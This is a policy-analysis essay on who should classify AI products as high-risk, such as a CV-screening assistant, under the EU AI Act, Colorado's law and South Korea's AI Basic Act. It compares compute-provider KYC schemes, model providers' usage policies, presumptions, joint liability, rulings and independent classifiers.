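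### Why banks can do the job at all

Banks make both kinds of error, and some make them for profit, but they have advantages that few other suppliers share. Laundering money through a bank means moving it, so the bank sees part of the offence. The car dealership can lie about its plans in January, but by September the bank can see cash deposits without matching car purchases. It still can't see where the cash came from, but it can ask, and refuse further business if the answer makes no sense.

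A bank also needs a licence to operate, and its supervisors can demand its files. Under the EU regulation, it must be able to show at any time that its checks suit the risks it has identified, so a low rating needs reasons that an inspector can compare with the customer's transactions. Supervisors can also penalise a bank for withholding information. New York's financial regulator did this to Swedbank in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, with a $50 million penalty that did not concern the bank's underlying anti-money-laundering controls.

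Heavy penalties help because a large bank can pay them and has a business it wants to keep, so it has more to lose than a start-up whose assets could not cover a fine.

Even a diligent bank sees only its own accounts. If the dealership deposited €36,000 a month at each of five banks, none would see the full €180,000, and each deposit would be below the €40,000 the bank had been told to expect. Article 75 of the EU regulation lets banks form partnerships to share information about higher-risk customers, including their transactions and the banks' own risk analyses. Each bank must still make its own assessment before acting on another bank's information. Otherwise, one bank's mistaken suspicion could lead all five to close an honest company's accounts.

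## Could model providers rate their customers' uses in the same way?

Like a bank, a foundation model provider that sells access over the internet has its customers' activity passing through its own systems, so it might be able to compare what a customer says with what the customer does. But the main proposals to bring know-your-customer rules into AI concern companies that rent out computing power, and the checks they describe would reveal little about whether a use is high-risk.

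### Checks on computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make compute providers check their largest customers. These providers, mostly cloud companies, rent out the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. The checks would apply once a customer's total use reached a threshold, which could start at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total use without looking at its code or data.

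The provider would warn customers at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any that reached it without completing the checks. It would verify the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and ask broadly what the computing power was for. It would also report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile, which might include companies under American export restrictions, companies with unclear funding, and those asking for far more computing power than the leading models need. The AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to uses rather than customers.

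Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't cover running finished models, because they wanted to find out who was building the most powerful ones. Even if running models counted, the applicant-screening assistant would fall far below the threshold. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or short piece of text, that it processes. If the assistant's model has 100 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens per CV, ranking a million CVs a year takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, it would take 50,000 years to reach a threshold of 2 × 10²⁵, which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4. A laboratory that trained an enormous model to forecast the weather could trigger a check even if the model had no use listed in Annex III.

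In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their foreign customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). Before opening an account, a company would have to verify the customer's identity, identify its beneficial owners, and collect its address, payment details, contact information and internet addresses. If a customer's order could result in training a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, the company would have 15 days to report it. The report would include the estimated number of operations and the customer's precautions against theft of the model.

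The proposal would therefore classify some models by their technical characteristics, but would not require cloud companies to ask whether anyone was using them to rank job applicants. The proposal has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. In 2026, he extended the national emergency underlying the other order for a year, according to a Federal Register notice, so part of the proposal's legal basis remains.

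The department has since taken a different approach to remote computing. Under an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that serves certain foreign companies above a set capacity, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule would apply in the same way to a Chinese weather service and a Chinese recruitment company.

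### Policies that customers apply to themselves

Model providers come closer to classifying uses in the rules they set for their own customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven areas in which an AI recommendation is high-risk, including law, medicine, credit and employment. The employment entry covers screening, ranking and rejecting candidates. A qualified person with the authority to change the assistant's ranking must therefore review it before anyone acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI helped produce the decision.

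Anthropic's list partly overlaps with Annex III. Anthropic treats advice on a person's own taxes as high-risk, but Annex III does not include it. Annex III lists several police uses as high-risk, while Anthropic generally forbids its customers to use its models for law-enforcement decisions. It may agree different terms with governments. Anthropic also exempts tasks in which the model applies a fixed rule without judging the individual. The tool that searches CVs for the words "welding certificate" would probably be exempt.

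A provider can also change its own categories without new legislation. Anthropic said in an earlier update that its high-risk requirements applied to output shown to consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The software company could then have argued that the requirements didn't cover an assistant sold to employers. The current policy has no such exclusion.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as employment, housing and credit without human review. The customer decides whether the rule covers its product, as it does under Anthropic's requirements. Both providers monitor for violations and can suspend an account, but the software company does not have to submit its assistant for a rating before selling it. The assistant would still be high-risk under the AI Act even with human review.

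Verification adds a check on who the customer is. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an organisation may have to provide its legal name, official documents and accurate information about its activities or intended use before it can use certain features. OpenAI may compare the answers with business registers and screen the organisation for risk. But a company could truthfully describe its product as "human resources software" whether the product calculates wages or ranks applicants. If OpenAI doesn't approve a company, the company can keep using the access it already has.

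### When the provider makes the decision

Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit applications built on its models and wait for approval. It then let developers who followed its policies proceed without waiting, and in November it stopped requiring registration and switched to automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI gives no reason in its list of changes, but reviewing every product in advance becomes much harder as the number of customers grows.

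OpenAI still requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law-enforcement uses. It considers the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and its approval covers only that use. Here the model provider is classifying its customers' uses, although it does so under its own category and presumably for few customers.

Both companies also decide who may use their models' most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's safeguards block some cybersecurity requests, but a customer with a legitimate reason can apply to its Cyber Verification Program to have these safeguards adjusted. By default, Anthropic approves only internal use, such as security work on the customer's own code, and requires a separate application for external use. An approved organisation must choose which of its workspaces the approval covers, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude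 Console*. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak Access, which has two tiers and checks individuals' identities. For biology, OpenAI vets the governance, biosafety and security of selected institutions, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

Anthropic has defined two classes for products that its cybersecurity customers build. In a "constrained" product, end users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Any other customer-facing product is "unconstrained". The company has not yet begun reviewing applications for either class. By analogy, the screening assistant would be constrained if recruiters saw only a ranked list, and unconstrained if they could type their own instructions. That difference matters for preventing misuse of the model, but both versions are high-risk under the AI Act because they rank applicants.

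A security company has to describe its work to these programmes because the model refuses some of its requests by default. That incentive would be hard to reproduce in recruitment. A model will rank CVs without special permission, so the software company gains nothing by applying. A provider could block CV comparisons until a customer applied, but that would also block a jobseeker who wanted to know how well her own CV matched a vacancy.

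### What the provider sees of the screening assistant

Suppose the software company buys access directly from the foundation model provider and lets it keep the prompts and answers. The provider then knows the company's name and payment details, and perhaps that it makes recruitment software. It also has thousands of prompts that each contain a job description, a CV and the same instruction to score the fit. Anyone who read ten of them would suspect that the customer was screening applicants.

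Request volume is another clue. If 300 different CVs arrive with the same job description in one afternoon, the sender is unlikely to be a jobseeker. This is much better evidence than the customer's industry, which was all the provider knew in the earlier example of 1,000 business customers.

Yet similar prompts can come from products with different ratings. A service that advises applicants on their own CVs, and so falls outside Annex III, might also send a CV and a job description and ask for a score. Researchers testing a model for bias might send 300 invented CVs for one imaginary job. To the provider, this would look like a real job with many applicants, although no one was hiring.

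A high-risk product can also look harmless from its prompts. The software company could use the language model only to copy qualifications from each CV into a table, then calculate the scores with ordinary code on its own servers. The provider would see only the copying, even though the product gives the recruiter a ranked list.

The provider can't see what the employer does with the ranking, whatever the prompts contain. One recruiter may read every application and use the scores as a second opinion, while another reads the top ten and rejects the rest. The provider can't tell whether the qualified reviewer that Anthropic requires spent five minutes on an application or approved the whole list unread. A bank sees the money move, but a model provider doesn't see the rejections, which recruiters make in their own offices using other software.

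Automated monitoring could help a provider decide which customers to question. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 customers have high-risk uses. If monitoring software flagged 90% of the high-risk uses and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would flag about 93 customers, 45 of them correctly. If the provider treated every flag as a final rating, it would make about 53 mistakes, compared with 50 if it rated everyone low, but it would miss only five high-risk uses instead of 50. Asking the 93 customers about their products could remove some of the wrong flags, although those with high-risk uses would have a reason to give misleading answers.

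### Customers the provider cannot see

Many companies get their model from a reseller, such as a cloud platform. The platform has the account details, and the model provider may not know who the customer is. Anthropic applies its usage policy to these customers too, but it needs the platforms' help to identify them. Customers who want to join its cybersecurity programme must ask their platform to link their account.

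OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. A law could go further and make resellers check customers on the model provider's behalf, much as one bank relies on another's checks. Commerce's 2024 proposal would do something similar for computing power. It would require American cloud companies to ensure that their foreign resellers check customers' identities, and to suspend resellers that keep breaking the rules on reporting AI training.

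Even then, the provider would not be able to identify the 200 employers using the screening assistant. OpenAI does not require a company to get approval merely to build a product on its models, and the employers have accounts only with the software company. The provider would have to ask that company who they are and how they use the assistant.

Some customers also have agreements under which the provider does not retain their prompts. The provider may still be able to scan each request as it arrives, but it can't go back later to look for a pattern or show an authority the evidence behind a rating. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded these customers from the cybersecurity programme. Anthropic now makes an exception for internal use by organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It also plans to let eligible organisations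 store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

Employers and hospitals have good reasons not to let a supplier keep CVs and patient records, so the missing data may come disproportionately from fields where high-risk uses are common.

Compute providers face a similar problem. Egan and Heim note that some offer "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. They suggest using the number of chip-hours and how the chips are connected to help distinguish training a model from running one. These measures would not show how the assistant is being used, because ranking CVs and filing them could use the same chips for the same number of hours.

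The developer of a downloadable model may have no customer relationship with the software company that uses it. The software company can copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and run the assistant on its own servers. The developer then receives no prompts or payments and cannot cut off access. If the software company rents servers instead, the cloud company knows how much computing power its customer uses but little about the product.

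Ranking CVs does not require the most capable model. If providers of hosted models became strict about recruitment, some integrators would switch to a somewhat weaker downloadable model to avoid the checks. Those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to switch. A law that left classification to foundation model providers would therefore need someone else to classify products built on downloadable models.

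### Easier supervision and conflicts of interest

An authority would still find it much easier to supervise a few dozen model providers than thousands of integrators. The largest providers can also afford substantial penalties. Egan and Heim recall that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, though customers also became more evasive. A penalty against one large model provider could similarly lead the others to report more, and even to report too much.

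Model providers can also find products that are missing from the EU's register. Prompts could show, for example, that a vaguely marketed "workplace productivity assistant" also scores employees. A suspicion would justify a question, even if the provider could not determine the correct rating.

A customer could avoid attention by dividing its work among several providers. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers share information to catch customers who do this, but warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing. They mention private set intersection, a technique that lets companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Model providers could use it too, but it would only show which customers they shared, and they would still have to work out what the combined product did.

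The provider would need details of the assistant's design, buyers and planned features to rate it reliably. Those details would be valuable to a provider that sold recruitment software or was considering it. The prompts already reveal the scoring instructions, which may be the most original part of the product. Providers do care about competition from their customers. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers to use its models' output to train competing models. A provider with the power to classify could also raise a rival's costs by giving its product a questionably high risk rating.

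The rival would need a way to challenge that rating. OpenAI currently does not allow manual changes to verification results or give additional details about a particular decision. That may be tolerable when a refusal denies a customer one optional feature, but it would be much harder to defend for a legal classification that costs €30,000. Even a contractor under IR35 receives the reasons for a decision she disputes.

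Liability would also give providers a reason to refuse whole sectors, as banks do when they drop money-transfer firms. Suppose a recruitment customer pays €5,000 a year, and the provider sees a 1% chance that it will wrongly rate the customer's use as low-risk and lose €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000, twice the revenue. Unless a cheap check can substantially reduce that chance, the provider does better to refuse all recruitment customers, including careful ones. OpenAI already bans some fields, including real-money gambling and political campaigning, whereas Anthropic states that its policy does not categorically exclude any industry. A strict duty to classify might make Anthropic's position expensive to maintain.

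## Can the duty be divided so that each party has reason to be honest?

A law can divide classification among several parties in at least six ways, each of which changes a different part of the threshold model. That model compares *q*, the chance that a product is high-risk, with *C*/(*pF*), the cost of compliance divided by the expected loss from a wrong low rating. With the earlier figures of €30,000 for *C* and €1 million for *F*, a company that knows its product is high-risk rates it honestly once *p*, the chance of detection, exceeds 3%.

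### A statement that travels with the product

IR35's status determination statements could serve as a template for classifying AI risk. Before each sale, the software company would write down whether its screening assistant is high-risk and why, naming the functions and the Annex III entries it had considered. The employer would receive the statement with the contract, and any reseller would have to pass it on. If the rating was wrong, whoever had withheld the statement or written it carelessly would bear the loss.

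This changes who bears *F*. It would probably also raise *p* a little, because even a company that classifies its product as outside Annex III would have to give its reasons to every customer, and some customers' lawyers could challenge them.

The easiest way for the software company to exploit this design is to buy evidence that it took care. Suppose a law firm will write a favourable opinion for €5,000, and the opinion protects the company from any penalty. The company then saves €25,000 by rating its product low, however often the authority inspects. To prevent this, the authority would have to check whether the facts in the statement were true and complete, and give little weight to the company simply having an opinion.

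Sometimes the rating will be wrong even though both companies took care. Under IR35, somebody always owes the tax. An AI law would likewise have to name a company to do the missing compliance work, and the software company is the obvious choice because it can change the product.

### The seller rates the product and the employer rates its use

The software company could instead classify the purpose it declares, and the employer could confirm that rating or correct it to reflect how its recruiters use the tool. Suppose 200 employers buy a tool that searches CVs for keywords, and 20 of them use it to reject all but the ten applicants with the most matches. A low rating from the software company would be wrong for those 20. Honest answers from the employers would correct all 20 errors, but ten would remain if half of the 20 confirmed the rating without thinking. The design works by improving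 *q*, the estimate of how likely the use is to be high-risk.

But an employer that corrects the rating upwards may be worse off for being honest, because under Article 25 of the AI Act it can take on all the duties the Act places on providers. The software company could also send out a form with "confirmed" already ticked. Asking the employer about facts instead of law would help. For example, the form could ask whether recruiters read applications outside the top ten. An employer can answer that without knowing Annex III, and an authority can check the answer against the tool's logs.

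Colorado's AI law is the closest example of this division, though legislators rewrote it before it took effect. The original 2024 act imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and was the first comprehensive state law to do so, according to Byte Back (2026). In 2026 a federal magistrate judge suspended its enforcement while the AI company xAI challenged it, LawFuel reports. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and mandatory risk-management programmes among the provisions removed. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

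The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the separate duties for developers and deployers but removes the high-risk category. The law covers a tool if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision in a field such as employment, housing or lending, so the same software can be covered at one employer and not at another.

The developer must tell deployers what the tool is for, its known limits, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how to monitor it. The deployer must tell people that it uses the tool, and explain an adverse decision within 30 days. It must also let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require integrators to collect and pass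 on their suppliers' documents.

In Colorado, an employer that adapts a tool only for its own use does not become a developer. Admitting to a high-risk use therefore brings far fewer duties than under Article 25, although there may be nobody to carry out the developer's duties for that use. Colorado's act exempts chatbots if nobody has marketed, configured or intended them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids such decisions. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot to get a ranking presumably intends to use it for such a decision, so the exemption should not protect her employer.

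However, the act gives suppliers a reason not to ask questions. A component maker does not count as a developer if it has no "actual knowledge" that someone has built its component into a covered tool. A foundation model provider that asks its customers whether they use its model for recruitment could lose that protection.

Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. For many first offences, *F* is therefore little more than the cost of complying late. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need 0.4 full-time-equivalent employees.

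### Presuming that a listed use is high-risk

Under a presumption, any AI tool that an employer uses in hiring would count as high-risk until a company proved otherwise. Annex III is a mild version of this, but the software company decides whether its own tool is exempt.

A presumption raises *p* by making wrong ratings easier to prove. Suppose an authority examines 20% of products each year and can prove that the product influenced decisions in a quarter of the relevant cases. The chance of detection is then 5%, and the software company gives a low rating to anything it thinks is less than 60% likely to be high-risk. If the presumption lets the authority prove its case in three quarters of the relevant cases, the chance of detection rises to 15% and the threshold falls to 20%.

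Colorado's rules may include a presumption of this kind. Crenshaw (2026) describes the October draft in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Under the draft, a tool is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

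Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption. He has a point, since a recruiter and a tool that each reject 90% of applicants will agree in 82% of cases even if their choices are unrelated. But only the employer knows what its recruiters read before deciding, so it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence. Without a presumption, employers can simply say that the law does not cover them, as many may have done in New York.

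CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, instead criticizes the test for how much a tool must influence a decision before the rules apply. The Colorado act covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision, while California's rules apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A higher threshold would reduce over-classification, but it would also let an employer avoid the rules by having a recruiter glance at each ranking.

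Employers could game a presumption by manufacturing the evidence, for instance by requiring recruiters to tick a box saying "I reviewed this application independently" 300 times in an afternoon. An authority could check how long each review took.

The presumption would also cost honest companies money. If it costs €8,000 to try to prove that an interview scheduler is low-risk, and the attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the seller pays €11,000 on average, including the cost of complying when the attempt fails. The seller of a high-risk product would find the same attempt worthwhile if it had more than about a 27% chance of fooling the authority.

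### Making both companies liable

Joint and several liability would let an authority or an injured applicant recover the whole loss from either the software company or the employer. Whichever paid could then claim a share from the other. This raises *F* for the richer company when the poorer one cannot pay.

Suppose a wrong low rating causes a loss of €1 million, both companies are equally at fault, and the software company has only €200,000. If each owes only its own half, the employer pays €500,000, the software company pays €200,000, and €300,000 goes unpaid. Under joint liability, the employer also covers this shortfall and pays €800,000. With a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss rises from €25,000 to €40,000. If a properly classified tool would cost the employer an extra €30,000, it would prefer to buy one only under joint liability.

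That gives the employer a reason to question a low rating, which it otherwise lacks. But if the chance of detection is only 2%, the expected loss is €16,000 and both companies still gain by keeping quiet. Joint liability may also make the employer less willing to report a problem it discovers later. Large employers might also stop buying from small software companies, even honest ones, because they could not pay their share.

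Contracts can undo much of the effect. A powerful employer could make the software company reimburse it for any penalty, or a powerful software company could demand the same from its customers. Colorado's act addresses this problem by voiding contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, with an exception that protects developers whose customers used the tool in unintended ways. The act creates no new joint liability. In a discrimination case, a court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Companies can still buy insurance, but an insurer may ask how they classified the product before it sets a price.

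### Asking the authority first

A company that doesn't know how to classify its product could ask the authority for a ruling. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows this. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a business must assess before deployment whether its system is "high-impact", the Korean equivalent of high-risk, and may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. High-impact uses include recruitment. According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, a foreign company above a certain size makes the request through its local representative.

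Asia Business Daily reports that under the draft decree of November 2025, the ministry would reply within 30 days. The ministry would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible effect on fundamental rights. The duty to assess applies to companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. The software company behind the screening assistant is clearly one of them, but an employer that only uses the assistant to hire its own staff may not be.

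A ruling replaces an uncertain *q* with a definite answer. Suppose it is free and accurate, and the software company thinks there is a 50% chance that its product is high-risk. At a 30% detection rate, the company would rate the product high if it had no ruling, and pay €30,000. If it asks for a ruling, it pays that only if the answer is "high", so its average cost falls to €15,000. At a 2% detection rate, rating the product low without asking costs €10,000 on average, which is less than €15,000, so the company does not ask.

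Asking for a ruling costs a company *qC* on average, while silently choosing a low rating costs *qpF*, so asking is cheaper whenever *pF* exceeds *C*, regardless of the company's own estimate, *q*. Companies will therefore request rulings only where enforcement is already strong enough to deter a company that knows its product is high-risk. Rulings can then spare cautious companies unnecessary compliance, but they do little about companies that expect to get away with a low rating.

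Korean fines are probably too small to create that pressure. A company can be fined at most 30 million won, less than €20,000 at recent exchange rates, for failing to tell users about high-impact AI, lacking a required local agent or ignoring an order to correct a violation. If compliance cost €30,000 in South Korea too, the fine alone would not deter even a company certain to be caught. The minister can also order a company to suspend the offending conduct, which could cost it far more.

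Both industry and civil society criticised the Korean rules before they took effect. CCIA (2025) had "serious concerns" about how the draft decree determined which systems were high-impact. Civil society groups complained that the high-impact category was too narrow, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). A confirmation procedure can't resolve that complaint, because the ministry has to apply the category as the law defines it.

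A company could game the procedure by describing its assistant as a filing tool, getting a favourable ruling and adding the ranking later. The ruling should therefore protect only the product the company described, and lapse when the product changes significantly. In the EU, companies might also look for the most lenient of 27 national authorities. Issuing rulings would also leave fewer officials to inspect companies that never asked for one. If 2,000 products each needed ten hours, the work would occupy about 12 officials for a year.

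### Paying someone else to decide

An independent classifier would not bear the cost of a high rating or risk losing sales. The software company would submit its assistant to an outside expert for rating. But if the company chooses and pays the expert, the expert has a reason to give a rating that will get them hired again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a solution to this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to submit an annual pollution audit, but they hired the auditors themselves. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

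The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

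Under the old system, the auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. This makes it unlikely that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. Actual pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

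Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, re-checks would achieve less if a plant could still choose its auditor, because auditors known for leniency would still win customers. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy had some effect of its own.

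For AI, the software company would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the authority would assign a classifier at random. If each rating cost €3,000 and the authority repeated 20% of them at the same price, the average cost would be €3,600 per product, which is small compared with €30,000 for compliance. In the threshold model, *C* no longer influences the decision because the classifier doesn't pay it, and the classifier's pay replaces *F*.

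The result is likely to be weaker than in Gujarat for two reasons. First, a second engineer can measure a smokestack's actual emissions, but a second classifier can only offer another judgement about a legal category. Second, if careful experts often disagree, paying classifiers for accuracy rewards them for guessing what the re-checker will say. Full definitions and published decisions on borderline products would reduce the problem.

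The software company also controls what the classifier sees. It could demonstrate the assistant with the ranking turned off, or never submit it. The Gujarat reform did not solve the problem of missing submissions. In the first year, 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74% under the old one. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

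### How the designs compare

The table assumes that an authority carries out at least some inspections.

| Design | Term it changes | Effect on wrong low ratings | Effect on wrong high ratings | Work for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling statement | Who bears *F* | Fewer, if the authority tests the stated facts | Small | Moderate |
| Seller rates, employer corrects | *q* | Fewer where the use differs from the declared purpose | Fewer, if employers may also correct downwards | Moderate |
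| Presumption | *p* | Fewer | More, especially at small companies | Lower per case, but it must judge rebuttals |
| Joint liability | *F* for the richer company | Fewer, if detection is likely enough | More | Low |
| Ruling on request | *q* | Small | Fewer | High |
| Independent classifier | Removes *C* from the decision | Far fewer among submitted products | Fewer, if pay depends on accuracy in both directions | High |

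A presumption works better when companies can also ask the authority for a ruling. The presumption makes it riskier for a company to rate its product low without telling the authority, so companies that are uncertain have a reason to ask. The ruling then corrects some of the over-classification that the presumption would otherwise cause. An independent classifier does much the same job as a ruling, so few legislators would want to pay for both on every product.

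### When "high" is always the safe answer

None of these designs necessarily penalises a company for rating a low-risk use as high. An integrator that overrates a risk at least pays the resulting costs itself, but a foundation model provider or an independent classifier needs another reason to avoid overrating it.

A legislator could add a penalty. If *G* is the penalty for a wrong high rating and *r* is the chance that an authority detects one, the threshold becomes

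$$q^* = \frac{C + rG}{pF + rG}$$

For a foundation model provider that pays none of the compliance cost, *C* is zero. If both kinds of error have a 30% chance of being detected, a penalty of about €111,000 for a wrong high rating would raise the provider's threshold from zero to 10%, the level at which compliance was worth its cost in the earlier example.

The same penalty would be a mistake for the integrator. Its threshold is already 10% because it pays for compliance, and the penalty would raise that threshold to 19%. The integrator would then rate more high-risk uses as low-risk. Penalties for over-rating should therefore apply only to parties that do not pay for the duties their ratings trigger.

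Even then, fining a party for honest caution seems harsh. The law could instead require a party that rates someone else's use to give reasons, and let the affected company appeal. It could limit fines to blanket ratings made without considering individual cases. Paying an independent classifier less when it rates a risk too high or too low would discourage both errors without a fine.

### Ratings that applicants never see

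A software company can contest a risk rating that is too high, but people harmed by one that is too low usually don't know the rating exists. Under Colorado's draft rules, an employer would have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. It would also have to explain, for instance, that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on the rules, argues that people must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it.

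But the employer owes this explanation only if the tool materially influenced its decision. If the employer wrongly concludes that the tool did not, the applicants most in need of an explanation won't get one. The AI Act's notice to applicants has the same weakness.

South Korea partly avoids this problem. According to DLA Piper, people affected by AI systems can ask for an explanation whether or not the system is high-impact, as far as providing one is technically and reasonably feasible. Reports and complaints can also lead the ministry to investigate. But an applicant still has to know that the employer used AI to ask.

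The simplest remedy would be a short notice for every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever its official rating. The notice would name the product, state the rating and give the reason in a sentence. It could work even if very few applicants complained. If each of 5,000 rejected applicants had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a complaint that exposed a wrong rating, the chance of detection would be almost 5%, more than the 3% needed to deter the software company.

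Businesses worry about revealing too much. Crenshaw objects to Colorado's plan to let people see their final scores, because competitors or fraudsters could use them to reconstruct how a model works. That may be a fair concern, but an applicant can question the classification without knowing her exact score, as long as she knows that the tool produced one.

A successful complaint may also help only one person. If a human reviewer in Colorado reverses a rejection, the applicant gets another chance, but the employer can keep treating the tool as exempt for everyone else. Employers could report how often reviewers reverse decisions made after a particular tool ranked the candidates. A high rate would suggest that the tool was influencing decisions.

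Public registers would make a notice more useful, because an applicant or her trade union could look up the product and read the seller's reasons. Requiring an entry for every AI product sold for hiring would close the gap in the EU's register at little cost per company. Colorado's act creates no register. A register still depends on sellers being honest, so a product sold as a "productivity assistant" that secretly scores staff might stay off it.

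An employee is much more likely to know about that scoring, so whistleblowers can raise *p* where complaints and registers fail. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation such as dismissal, to reports of breaches of the act. Colorado's act has no whistleblower protection of its own. If six employees know that a rating is false, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 6%.

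Protecting whistleblowers works best against deliberate evasion, because in those cases somebody knows that the rating is wrong. It helps less with honest mistakes, and in a company of four people, the boss can easily guess who made the report. The law should also protect recruiters at the employer, since they may be the only people who know that nobody reads past the top ten candidates.
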